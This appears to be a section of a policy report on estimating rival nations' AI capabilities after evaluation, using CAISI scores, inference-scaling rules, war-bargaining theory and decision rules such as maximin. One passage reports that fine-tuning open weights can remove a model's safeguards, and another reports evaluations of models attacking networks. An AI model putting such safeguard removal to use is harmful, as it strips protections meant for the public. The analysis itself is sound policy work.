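An analyst could treat a rival's model in much the same way, by recording its measured score and adding a standard allowance for enhancements. Everyone could see the allowance, and the analyst could revise it as evidence came in. This would be better than adding a different amount to each report depending on the mood at the time.

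The comparison with missiles has limits. A missile can lift only so much weight, and foreign analysts can learn a good deal about that limit from flight tests. No equivalent limit is known for a model's weights. The closest is perhaps the base model's score over many attempts, but it limits the gains from only one kind of further training, and only if Yue and colleagues are right. Enhancements also don't always add up as warheads do, since a second enhancement may add nothing.

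### A worked example on CAISI's scale

CAISI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, Claude Opus 4.6 999 and GPT-5.5 1260, with each additional 200 points tripling the odds of solving a given task. Suppose an analyst assumes that all the enhancements a foreign ministry might add would together triple V4 Pro's odds, though nobody has measured such a gain for this model. A task it solves 25% of the time has odds of 1 to 3. Tripling them gives 1 to 1, or a 50% success rate.

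| Assumed enhancement of V4 Pro | Score | Success on a task it first solved 25% of the time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 800 | 25% | 199 points below Opus 4.6 |
| One tripling | 1000 | 50% | Level with Opus 4.6 |
| Two triplings | 1200 | 75% | 60 points below GPT-5.5 |
| Three triplings | 1400 | 90% | 140 points above GPT-5.5 |

After two triplings, V4 Pro would still trail GPT-5.5, but their ranges would be only four points apart, because CAISI's margin of error is 28 points either way for both models. V4 Pro would need 2.3 triplings to match GPT-5.5.

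Results from earlier experiments give some idea of whether one or two triplings is a sensible allowance. Converting the change in odds to CAISI's scale gives the following figures:

| Enhancement | Score before and after | Odds multiplied by | Approximate points |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1's training, compared with V3, on software repair | 42.0% → 49.2% | 1.3 | 53 |
| METR's tools and choice of actions for GPT-4 | 30% → 38% | 1.4 | 65 |
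| Land's system for ARC-AGI-2, compared with GPT-5.2 | 52.9% → 72.9% | 2.4 | 159 |
| Google's AI co-mathematician on FrontierMath | 19% → 48% | 3.9 | 249 |
| R1's training, compared with V3, on AIME 2024 | 39.2% → 79.8% | 6.1 | 330 |

These figures come from average scores, which understate the change on individual tasks when some tasks are much harder than others. They may also overstate the gains, because most of the examples are successes that somebody thought worth publishing, METR's gain was not statistically significant, and Land's system used other models besides GPT-5.2. Gains well above one tripling on a single benchmark have already happened. None of these cases reached two triplings, a ninefold increase, though the largest came fairly close.

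An overall gain of 200 points is harder to achieve than 200 points on one benchmark, because CAISI's overall score gives equal weight to five fields. An enhancement that tripled the odds in cyber and had no effect in the other four might raise the overall score by only about 40 points. The gains from R1's training were uneven, at 330 points in mathematics and 53 in software repair.

The combined gain from several enhancements may not equal the sum of their separate gains, for the reasons Davidson and colleagues gave. A scaffold that lets a model test its code and a budget that allows more attempts may both help it solve the same tasks, in which case adding the second gains little. In other cases, one enhancement makes another possible, as fine-tuning did for the Qwen model and its harness. An analyst who adds two allowances of 200 points should therefore state that this assumes neither effect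 is large.

The overall figure can also mislead about the particular field a government cares about. On CAISI's hacking challenges, V4 Pro scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%. Tripling V4 Pro's odds on every challenge would raise its average to at most 59%, and tripling them again would raise it to at most 81%. Two triplings might therefore take V4 Pro past GPT-5.5 at hacking, even though its overall score would remain lower. This calculation compares an improved V4 Pro with GPT-5.5 as CAISI tested it, but users can enhance GPT-5.5 too. The comparison is therefore useful for judging whether V4 Pro could reach a known level of danger, but not for judging which model is ahead.

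### Which bounds hold for which models

The best bounds are available for open-weight models, because evaluators can fine-tune the weights, try several scaffolds and large budgets, and repeat the work on the same files every few months. They can then set a conditional bound, such as "no more than this in cyber, for an attacker who spends $10 million and uses methods known in July". They can also add an allowance for gains made before the next test, and if a re-test exceeds it, they will know it was too small. The bound doesn't apply to a ministry with a much larger budget or with private training data that the evaluators can't imitate.

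Only the owner of a closed model can do all of this. Outsiders can establish lower bounds by testing the model through the service, but their failure to elicit a capability is weak evidence that the owner, with full access, would also fail. An upper bound therefore depends on the owner's tests, which outsiders can check only if the owner allows it. A rival's laboratory has little reason to allow it, so its competitors have to add a margin to their estimates, based on models they can examine.

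An unreleased model has no score to add an allowance to, and the gap between unreleased and public models can matter a great deal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi discusses a METR investigation at Anthropic, published in November 2026, which concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. He quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who points out that the acceleration is visible only when the data include internal models stronger than the public ones. Anthropic gave METR access to those models but redacted parts of the analysis.

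An analyst can still use a chip count to estimate the most a rival could run a secret model, and can treat the best open-weight model as the minimum capability the rival has. Above that minimum, the analyst can give a range based on how far known laboratories' internal models are ahead of their public ones. That range is a judgment, and outsiders have no test that can turn it into an upper bound.

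## The argument for assuming the worst, premise by premise

A government that cannot set an upper bound on a rival's model still has to decide how much to spend on defences and how far to trust the rival. It could simply assume the worst. The argument for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A rival's model can gain materially in capability after evaluators have assessed it.
2. Outsiders cannot see the gain in time to respond.
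3. Nobody can set a usable ceiling on the gain.
4. Underestimating the model costs more than overestimating it.
5. Therefore, a government should treat the rival's model as if it had no ceiling.

Several authors hold parts of this argument. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, argues that users can raise a model's performance by spending more on running it, and that developers could greatly improve their best models without outsiders knowing. But he expects the gains from running time to level off, so he does not hold the whole argument. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies a well-known theory of war to the race for superintelligent AI and argues that there is a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack. The conclusion also resembles a much older assumption in neorealism, the theory of international politics associated with Kenneth Waltz. According to Brooks,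 in *Dueling Realisms*, neorealism assumes that states always plan for the worst case, but he denies that rational states have to.

### Why hidden strength worries governments

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) compares the security dilemma to the Stag Hunt. If all the hunters work together, they trap a stag and eat well. If one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will go after a rabbit before they do. In the same way, two states may both prefer mutual restraint to an arms race, and each may still build weapons for fear of being the only one to hold back.

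How strongly a state feels that fear depends on how badly it would suffer if the other cheated. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait until an aggressor on the Continent had made its intentions clear. Austria, with strong powers on its borders, would have been in grave danger by then, so it tried to control what happened inside neighbouring states. American officials disagreed over the hydrogen bomb because they judged their country's vulnerability differently. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had a large enough margin of safety to survive a Russian lead, while supporters thought a Russian lead would almost certainly bring catastrophe. A government's response to possible hidden gains in a rival's model should likewise depend on both the size of the gains and the government's own vulnerability.

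In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon asks why rational leaders would ever fight, since war destroys some of what they could have divided. In his example, two states are dividing $100, and a war would give the winner everything but cost each side $20. If both believe the odds are even, each expects $50 − $20 = $30 from war, and both will prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of winning, each expects $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. More generally, if one side puts its chance of winning at p and the other puts its own at r, together they expect 100p + 100r − 40 dollars from war, which is more than the $100 available whenever p + r is above 1.4.

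Fearon's main example of such a disagreement is the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked immediately. The two sides' estimates of their own chances of victory add up to nearly 1.5. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew what a decade of reform and training had done for its army. But it could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and revealing its war plan would have made the plan less likely to work.

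A defence ministry that had secretly improved an AI model would face the same difficulty. Rivals would suspect a bluff if it only announced the new capability, and they could fix their systems if it demonstrated how its agents broke into a network. But Fearon points out that states have reasons to exaggerate their strength as well as to hide it. Leaders who know that the other side has private information should therefore doubt their own estimates and not adjust every one upward, because the correction could go in either direction. Z.ai, for instance, claimed more for GLM-5.2's programming ability than CAISI's tests suggested.

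In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) model states that gain power by investing in their armed forces. If everyone can see the investment, peace prevails, because the threat of a preventive war deters any investment that would shift the balance of power quickly. If a state can hide the investment, it may hope to finish a weapon before its rival finds out. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that the state is arming.

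Further training and a private scaffold are investments that are easy to hide. The comparison with Debs and Monteiro is weaker on scale, because they write about shifts large enough to be worth a war, and nobody has shown that enhancing an existing model can cause a shift that large. Uncertainty about a rival's strength isn't enough to start a war either, because, as *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) observes, states that never fight each other are also uncertain about each other.

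### The level and the gap

There is good evidence that a model's capability can rise after an assessment. Better memory settings alone added about 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3. The best objection is that the worried government can use the same methods. If both sides use them, the rival's model improves, but the gap between the two sides' models may stay the same.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), an earlier version of Ord's report, offers a rule of thumb for working this out. It counts compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

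effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. By this rule, running a model with ten times the compute improves it as much as pre-training it with about five times the compute (10^0.7). Suppose the leading country trained its model with ten times as much compute as its rival. The table shows the result when each side also uses more compute to run its model.

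| Rival's increase in inference compute | Leader's increase | Rival's gain, in equivalent training compute | Leader's remaining advantage, in equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 10 times |
| 27 times | None | 10 times | None |
| 27 times | 27 times | 10 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 10 times | 25 times | 2 times |
| 10 times | 100 times | 5 times | 50 times |

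In the last row, the rival's model has improved a great deal since its assessment, but the rival is further behind than before. A report that mentioned only one of these facts would be accurate, but it would alarm or reassure a minister depending on which one it mentioned.

The rule is too rough for estimates. In the later version, Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in inference is worth 3 to 10 times the pre-training compute, and adds that gains often plateau after a few orders of magnitude.

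Chips probably favour the United States. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies, and that Z.ai has allegedly delayed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. DeepSeek is trying to move to chips from the Chinese company Huawei. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. If both countries had the same number of chips and arithmetic were the only limit, China would have a twenty-fifth of the United States' inference compute. By the rule of thumb, that disadvantage would be nearly as large as the effect of a tenfold cut in training compute. The gap is smaller for memory speed, which often limits how fast a model writes. The Huawei chip reads memory at about a fifth of Rubin's speed, a disadvantage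 equivalent to roughly a threefold cut in training compute.

Tom's Hardware suggests that the Chinese lag, now between three and six months, could grow to as much as nine if American companies also make their models harder to distil. The forecast is assembled from several reports, and the article's figures for the current lag don't all come from the same kind of test.

Newer models also gain more from large token budgets on long cyber tasks, which helps whichever country has the newest models. Cheap open-weight models help the country that is behind, because a token from DeepSeek's model costs far less than one from a leading American model, so a small stock of chips can do more. If the leader's methods reach a plateau first, a rival that keeps spending may also catch up. The gap between the countries can therefore grow or shrink, and estimating the strength of one country's model is not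 enough to tell which is happening.

Whether the level or the gap matters depends on the harm a government fears. If both sides are searching the same software for flaws, the gap matters because the defender wants to find and repair them first. But an attack on a hospital with outdated software needs only a certain level of skill, and a better American model won't protect that hospital until somebody uses it to fix the hospital's computers. The level is also what matters for weapons that defenders have no good way to stop, even with more capable models.

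A shortage of chips matters less to a state that cares about only a few tasks. Ord expects open-weight models to become somewhat less important as the cost of running them rises, since anyone who gets the weights for free must still pay for inference. But he makes an exception for people who need high performance on a few tasks, such as finding information about biological weapons. A state could give one such task 100,000 times the usual compute even if it lacked the chips to do so across a whole economy, although the model might not be able to use it all.

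The objection therefore succeeds against anyone who treats a rival's improvement as a change in the balance of power, but the rival's model could still become capable of serious harm.

### Whether outsiders can see the gain in time

Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why rivals used to be easier to watch. When progress came mainly from larger pre-training runs, a developer needed huge amounts of computing power and electricity, which governments could track. Researchers had also measured how performance rises with compute and data, so an observer who knew those inputs could roughly predict a new model's strength. Neither method works as well when capability comes from reasoning techniques. Ord adds that a developer can spread inference over many smaller data centres instead of using one large one.

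Both authors were writing in 2025, when reports suggested that further increases in pre-training were bringing disappointing returns. Their point about visibility holds even if pre-training continues to grow, because watching data centres will still miss any part of the gain that comes from elsewhere.

However, knowledge of new methods spreads. DeepSeek explained in a paper how it had trained R1, and the inventors of many scaffolds publish their designs. Foreign evaluators can then apply these methods to the rival's open weights and measure the gain themselves. CAISI took only about three weeks to assess GLM-5.2 after its release, and retesting the same weights with a new scaffold could be quicker. When a model's weights are open and the method is published, outsiders can sometimes learn of a gain before the rival's ministry has used it.

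This doesn't help with a method its inventors keep secret, or with training on classified data. Developers publish voluntarily, and they may stop once a technique becomes valuable enough.

"In time" also depends on how quickly the government can respond. Suppose a new technique becomes public four months after a rival starts to use it, evaluators need one month to measure its effect, and network operators then take six months to repair their systems. The rival has an advantage for 11 months. If evaluators had learned of the technique on the first day, the advantage would still have lasted seven months. Halving the repair time would shorten the advantage by three months, and it would work equally well against techniques that nobody had detected.

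Governments can also agree to reveal more to each other. Jervis argues that inspection eases the security dilemma when each side is willing to cooperate if the other does. Inspectors can't guarantee that a state will never develop hostile aims, but they can relieve immediate fears and warn of later dangers. Dividing a large agreement into small exchanges has a similar effect, because each side can check whether the other has kept its word before risking more.

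An AI agreement could follow this pattern, starting with limited tests of a few models and extending access only if both sides comply. But a ministry that let inspectors see its best tools would lose part of their value, the same difficulty that prevented Japan from explaining its plans in 1904.

Publishing a model's weights is unusually credible disclosure because anyone can check what the model does. But it reveals nothing about a better model that the state has kept back. The claim that outsiders cannot see gains in time is therefore reasonable for secret models and private methods, but often wrong for published ones.

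### From an unknown ceiling to no ceiling

Evaluators can set conditional bounds on open-weight models, but they have no way to do this for a rival's secret models. If a "usable" ceiling is one that a government can rely on for years, whatever the rival does, then no usable ceiling exists today.

It doesn't follow that every level above the measured score is equally likely. Ord stresses that current ways of using more inference reach plateaus, and that getting past them takes substantial research and engineering, not just more compute. Forethought says that someone who gave a GPT-4-level model 100,000 times its usual inference compute might not be able to use most of it well. A rival with plenty of chips but few skilled engineers could get stuck at such a plateau.

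Past plateaus have not lasted. OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model. But raising a plateau takes work, so very large gains should usually be less probable than moderate ones, at least over a few months. An analyst can express this as a range with a long upper tail, even if the tail has no known end. An analyst who treats the model as having no ceiling discards that information and plans for an outcome they consider very unlikely.

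### What it costs to overestimate

A government that underestimates a rival's model may leave its power stations, banks and military networks open to attack. If it overestimates the model, the obvious harm is that it spends money on defences it didn't need. Caution looks worth the money to a government that compares only these two outcomes.

Jervis rejects this way of counting. He argues that the main drawbacks of reacting quickly and severely to a rival's arms are the lost benefits of cooperation and the greater danger of needless arms races and wars. Statesmen who overlook this think they can "play it safe" by adding weapons whenever in doubt. He cites a 1903 memorandum in which the British army considered railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The army compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia did, and if both did, then concluded in favour of building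 without mentioning the possibility that neither country would build one.

Governments that don't see how threatening they look may also misread how rivals respond. When American senators examined the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by it must have a guilty conscience. If each side reasons this way, it will treat the other's protests and countermeasures as proof of hostile intentions. A state that trains a larger cyber force because it assumed the worst about a rival's model may soon find the rival doing the same and conclude that its assumption was correct.

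An exaggerated estimate can also make attacking first look sensible. In Fearon's model, neither side can trust the other to keep the peace if

chance of winning by attacking first − chance of winning if attacked first > the two sides' combined costs of war

Here the costs are shares of whatever is in dispute. Suppose war would cost each side 20% of the total, for a combined 40%. If a state thinks it would win 70% of the time by attacking first and 40% of the time if attacked, the difference is 30 points, which is less than the combined cost, so a stable peace is possible. If the state then treats the rival's model as unlimited and cuts its estimated chance of winning if attacked to 10%, the difference grows to 60 points and exceeds the combined cost, although nothing about the rival has changed. Fearon thinks such first-strike advantages have probably been important in only a few wars, but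 the example shows how an assumption that officials adopted for safety could increase the danger.

Governments have made this kind of error before. In *War and Chance*, Friedman (2019) recalls that experts overestimated the chances that Saddam Hussein was pursuing weapons of mass destruction in 2003.

A government that assumes its rival always has a far better model hidden somewhere may also reject agreements that would have made it safer. No inspection can satisfy it, and it will turn down even a limited agreement to report accidents or keep AI away from certain weapons. Some of these agreements would be useful however strong the rival's models were.

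Jervis accepts that underestimation can be disastrous too. He argues that the British treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War, and that their policy helped to destroy Europe. Underestimating a dangerous rival may well be worse than overestimating one, but how much worse depends on what the government would do in response to a high estimate. For some responses, overestimating may be just as bad or worse.

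### Weighing the two errors

If a government can attach even rough costs to the two errors, it can work out how probable the high estimate must be before acting on it. Let p be the probability that the high estimate is right, U the cost of having underestimated the rival, and O the cost of having overestimated it. Acting on the high estimate has the lower expected cost if

p × U > (1 − p) × O, or p > O / (O + U)

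If underestimating the rival does ten times as much harm as overestimating it, the government should act on the high estimate once its probability is above 1/11, or about 9%. The government may therefore be right to prepare for a strong model that analysts think the rival probably doesn't have. By the same reasoning, it should not act on the high estimate if the probability is only 3%.

The ratio differs for each precaution. The figures below are invented, but they give an idea of how widely the threshold could vary.

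| Response to a high estimate | Cost of underestimating : cost of overestimating | Act if the probability is above |
|---|---|---|
| Repair known flaws in public networks | 100 : 1 | 1% |
| Stockpile spare equipment for the power grid | 10 : 1 | 9% |
| Start a crash programme to build stronger models | 3 : 1 | 25% |
| Attack the rival's data centres | 1 : 2 | 67% |

Network repairs are useful against ordinary criminals and do not threaten anyone, so a small chance of a strong rival justifies them. An attack on data centres would start a war, which would be needless if the rival's strength had been overestimated. Assuming the worst hides this difference because it means using the same estimate for every decision.

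Under this rule, better testing can change what a government should do. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a rival's open-weight model can carry out a certain attack, and testers find no sign of the ability. If the tests would detect the ability only 30% of the time when the model has it, the probability falls to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.80), or about 15%. If they would detect it 80% of the time, the probability falls to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.80), or about 5%. With a threshold of 9%, the government should still prepare for the attack after the weaker test, but after the stronger one the money would probably do more good elsewhere.

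Friedman writes that the most important judgements about international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method can reliably predict the outbreak of wars. But a government doesn't need an exact probability, only a judgement of whether it is above or below the threshold for each decision. If analysts put it between 15% and 40%, the power grid needs spare equipment and the rival's data centres should be left alone. The threshold for the crash programme falls within that range, so more evidence would be most useful for that decision.

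### When only the worst case counts

The argument moves from the premise that the model's ceiling is unknown to the advice to treat the model as unlimited. That step needs a decision rule that ignores probabilities, such as maximin, under which the decision-maker chooses the policy whose worst result is least bad.

The next table compares three policies, again with invented losses.

| Policy | Rival's model is about as strong as measured | It is much stronger | It is far stronger than any known model |
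|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the measured score | 0 | 50 | 100 |
| Add a margin and repair defences | 5 | 10 | 80 |
| Build up forces as fast as possible | 40 | 40 | 60 |

The worst losses are 100, 80 and 60, so maximin recommends the fastest possible build-up. Suppose excellent tests then lower the probability of the last column from 50% to 0.1%. Maximin gives the same advice, because no test can rule the case out and the rule ignores probability. A government that followed this rule would have no reason to pay for evaluations of its rival's models. It would also have to reach the same conclusion about any country that might have a secret model, including its allies.

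The choice that minimizes expected loss depends on the evidence. If the three columns have probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the expected loss is 17.5 for relying on the measured score, 10 for adding a margin and 41 for the build-up, so adding a margin is best. If strong intelligence evidence raised the probability of the last column to 80% and left 10% for each of the others, the expected losses would be 85, 65.5 and 56, and the build-up would be best. Minimizing expected loss can therefore justify drastic action, but only with evidence that a drastic threat is likely.

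A third rule, minimax regret, uses no probabilities and selects the policy whose largest regret is smallest. A policy's regret is the difference between its loss and the loss of the policy that would have been best in the same case. If the rival's model turns out to be as strong as measured, the regret of the build-up is 40, because relying on the score would have led to no loss. The largest regrets in the table are 40 for relying on the score, 20 for adding a margin and 40 for the build-up, so the rule selects adding a margin.

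That result depends on the last column. If there is no limit to how strong the rival's model might be, an analyst could replace the losses there with 1,000, 900 and 600. The largest regret from adding a margin is then 300, and minimax regret also recommends the build-up. With the original probabilities, expected cost still favors adding a margin over the build-up, with an expected loss of 51 compared with 68. But a large enough imagined disaster could dominate expected cost too, unless its probability falls at least as fast as its size grows. Analysts who use expected cost therefore have to judge how quickly the probability of extreme gains falls as their size grows.

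Maximin isn't consistently cautious, because its advice depends on which disasters the analyst lists. Suppose a rapid build-up might frighten the rival into a war it had not planned, with a loss of 120. The build-up now has the worst possible result in the table, so maximin recommends adding a margin instead. An analyst who lists only the dangers of the rival's model will reach the opposite conclusion from one who also lists the dangers of responding to it. The advice in the 1903 memorandum likewise depended partly on leaving out the outcome in which nobody built a railway.

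According to Brooks, neorealists have three reasons for assuming that states plan for the worst case. War can destroy a state, nobody can be certain of another state's intentions, and only a state's own defences can protect it. He accepts that these conditions may hold but denies that they force a rational state to ignore probabilities. States have often taken some military risk for the sake of their economies, as Britain did in the mid-1930s and the Soviet Union did in the late 1980s. The British example also shows that weighing probabilities can go badly if the probabilities are wrong. Brooks leaves open whether states usually plan for the worst case or weigh probabilities, but the argument about AI models depends on the worst-case assumption and includes no defence of it.

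There is some evidence that revising estimates makes states safer. *Peaceful Uncertainty* presents a model in which states continually update their estimates of future shifts in power, based on past and present capabilities. These states fight less than those in standard models, which assume that everyone knows in advance how power will shift. Tests on historical wars support this result. The study concerns power in general, and AI capabilities may change too quickly for past measurements to be a good guide. But the result gives a government another reason to repeat its tests rather than rely on a fixed assumption.

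### The conclusion that survives

Without maximin, the premises support a weaker conclusion. A government should treat a rival's measured score as a provisional estimate that may soon be too low, and it should state how much improvement it is allowing for and when it will test again. It should prepare for the upper end of that range with measures that cost little and threaten nobody, especially where a certain level of capability would be enough to cause serious harm. Before an arms build-up or an attack, it should require evidence that the rival's model is probably that strong. The lack of a known ceiling on the model's capability is not evidence of this.

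## How governments have treated rival models in 2025 and 2026

Public statements from 2025 and 2026 allow a partial check of whether governments treat a rival's model as having no limit on its capability. Officials who did so would have little use for measured scores. They would avoid saying how far behind the rival was and would call for drastic measures whatever the test results. Public statements are weak evidence about secret planning, since a ministry can quote a moderate figure in public while preparing for something much worse.

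### Lags quoted in months

When CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said DeepSeek was "trailing far behind". MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds* (2025) quotes him as adding that this weakness showed why relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He was warning customers about an inferior product, not about hidden strength.

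American politicians and policy experts have mostly measured China's lag in AI in months. Former White House AI czar David Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months in June 2026, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. The think tank AEI reports that Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told a congressional hearing that China was generally considered about seven months behind. In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Chinese models were potentially only three to six months behind. Britain's AISI has also published an estimate, of four to seven months in cyber, from what it called its first public analysis of the question, as Clark (2026) notes in *Import AI 465*.

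Companies give similar estimates. In *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, the Freeman Spogli Institute's transcript of a podcast recorded soon after Kimi K3 came out, Anthropic's head of national security policy, Tarun Chhabra, says his company is six to nine months ahead of the best Chinese models. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, guesses about six months. Chhabra also thinks the lead would be around 18 months if Chinese developers did not distil American models, which would mean distillation shortens it by 9 to 12 months. He gave no calculation for the 18-month figure, and Anthropic is campaigning against distillation.

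These statements count against the prediction, because someone who quotes a lag in months believes that tests of the rival's models are informative. But a lag describes the gap between two countries, so an official could believe that China is seven months behind and still not know how much a Chinese ministry could get out of a model it already has.

### The Five Eyes warning

In a statement on 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) said they expected frontier models to transform both cyber attack and defence and to exceed industry's expectations. They wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months" (Five Eyes cyber security agencies, 2026).

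The statement names no company, model or rival state. It advises boards and executives to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install security updates faster, replace unsupported software, restrict access and rehearse for a breach. These precautions are cheap and threaten no one, so the agencies could recommend them without assuming that a much stronger attacker was likely.

In one sentence, the agencies come close to addressing growth after release, warning that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years". The warning would apply to an estimate made outdated by a better scaffold, but the agencies attribute it to the rapid pace of frontier development, which suggests that they mainly had new models in mind.

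Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said the warning underscored that China was "just months, if not now weeks, away" from matching American capabilities, according to CyberScoop's *Intel agencies*. Officials told Axios' *Behind the Curtain* that the fast rise of Chinese and Japanese models helped explain the urgency. Axios adds that both countries had narrowed the gap faster than intelligence agencies had anticipated. The article also quotes President Trump as saying that "we're beating China by a lot".

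If the agencies were surprised, they should raise their estimates and widen their ranges, as Cotra did when her forecasts proved too low. An underestimate doesn't show that there is no limit. Axios doesn't report the agencies' forecasts, so readers can't tell how large any error was.

The Japanese company Sakana AI says its Fugu Ultra, a scaffold that switches between publicly available models, can match Anthropic's Mythos. If that is true, existing models have gained a great deal of capability without any change to their weights, which is the kind of enhancement this argument depends on. But the claim is Sakana's own, and Japan is an American ally, not a rival.

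### The 2026 threat assessment

American intelligence agencies publish an unclassified assessment of threats to the country every year. The March 2026 edition calls AI a "defining technology for the 21st century" and China the most capable competitor in it, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026). The assessment also has a section on technological challenges for the first time, and describes China as aiming to displace American leadership in AI by 2030 (Kozlowskyj, *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, 2026).

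The 2025 assessment, as quoted by Dawn, had already said that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy with the same goal and date. American analysts use that phrase only for their most confident judgements, and here they used it to describe what China intends. A plan to overtake the United States by 2030 also implies that the United States is still ahead.

In its foreword, the U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) tells readers to be "cautious about thinking that every problem in the world directly threatens us", but also warns against underrating real threats. A government that planned for the worst case everywhere could not follow this advice, because it requires weighing dangers against each other.

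The Pentagon has come closer to the argument's premise about the consequences of errors. The Cipher Brief reports that the military AI strategy Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January 2026 declared moving too slowly riskier than moving imperfectly. But the strategy concerns how fast America's own forces adopt AI, and The Cipher Brief complains that the budget did not follow it. Kozlowskyj also finds that cuts to federal technology research contradict the threat assessment. A government preparing at any cost for a rival it believed had no limits would not make these choices, though budgets depend on many things besides fear of China.

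### An assessment within 72 hours

Daniel Remler's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national security risk assessment of Chinese advanced AI systems within 72 hours of their release. By 12 June, the department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, all weeks or months late.

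Part of the delay came from the testers' superiors. A former State Department official writes in Just Security that CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but that the results stayed inside the government for months while Commerce's leaders failed to decide what to do. CAISI and AISI later published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its launch, which was fast by earlier standards but four days over the proposed limit.

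A 72-hour test would give defenders an early minimum estimate of what the model can do, but little information about the maximum, because three days leave hardly any time to improve a scaffold or to train the model further, as Z.ai did to get GLM-5.3 from the base model of GLM-5.2. CNAS also proposes a classified testing programme at the Department of Energy and twice-yearly reports on China's AI industry. Those could detect later gains if somebody retests old models.

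CNAS bases its case for urgency on the absolute capability of Chinese models, so the case doesn't require that capability to grow without limit. Remler argues that Washington should ask what Chinese systems can already do instead of how they rank against American ones, because rankings make policymakers complacent when the American lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks. A Chinese model that could run a cyber campaign by itself would be dangerous even if an American model were better. Chhabra makes the same point about distillation. He says it keeps Chinese developers behind the frontier but can still carry them past a dangerous level of capability.

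The detailed part of the report discusses what users can do to a model after release. According to a Chinese translation in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026) (roughly, "US hawks' report makes a rare admission of losing on two fronts"), fine-tuning can cheaply weaken or remove a model's safeguards, and compression can shrink models enough to run on military hardware with little power or memory. Both changes could make a published model more dangerous, but removing refusals mainly frees skills the model already has, and compression loses some accuracy. In discussing GLM-5.2, CAISI likewise warned that users who run open weights themselves can get around the safeguards. Neither document estimates how much more capable a model could become.

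In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary and state the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated network, but they make no allowance for a larger token budget or a better scaffold. From K3's one complete run, they conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself when someone directs it to and gives it initial access. This conclusion describes a level of capability under stated conditions, and a defender can act on it.

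### Why the anxiety persists

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, argues in the newsletter ChinaTalk that evaluation results don't ease American fears about Chinese AI. Chinese models have consistently trailed American ones in evaluations over the past year, yet people in Washington keep describing China as catching up or winning. Several people told her during a visit there that the United States should get further ahead so that it could then slow down. When she asked how far ahead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

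Her main example is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He writes that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows, which treats the lead as a definite amount. But he also wants democracies to keep that lead "as large as possible". Although this view assumes that the rival's strength is limited, it sets no limit on the margin of safety America needs. The result could be much like assuming the worst, because no measured lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down.

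Qian thinks people fill the gap with evidence about other things, such as talent, electricity and data. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power can't replace advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, so stories about researchers returning to China are also misleading. Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of the text on the web, so laboratories in both countries train on much the same data.

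Qian argues persuasively that these advantages would not soon put China ahead. Her psychological explanation, that a hidden fear makes people overreact to selective evidence, is harder to check, and some of the anxiety has a simpler cause. If Chinese models stay seven months behind while both countries improve, they will still reach every dangerous level of capability seven months after American models do, and someone who accepts all of Qian's figures can still worry about that.

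JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) gives a different reason for doubt. Neither government nor any of the companies has much incentive to disclose its progress or constraints, so the true state of the competition is rarely visible until an event such as the release of DeepSeek's R1 exposes it. The bank concludes that the gap between models is narrower than benchmarks suggest. It also counts energy as a growing Chinese advantage, while Qian thinks a chip shortage makes the extra power much less useful. They differ partly because Qian asks whether China could overtake the US during a short American slowdown, while the bank looks at the whole economy over a longer period.

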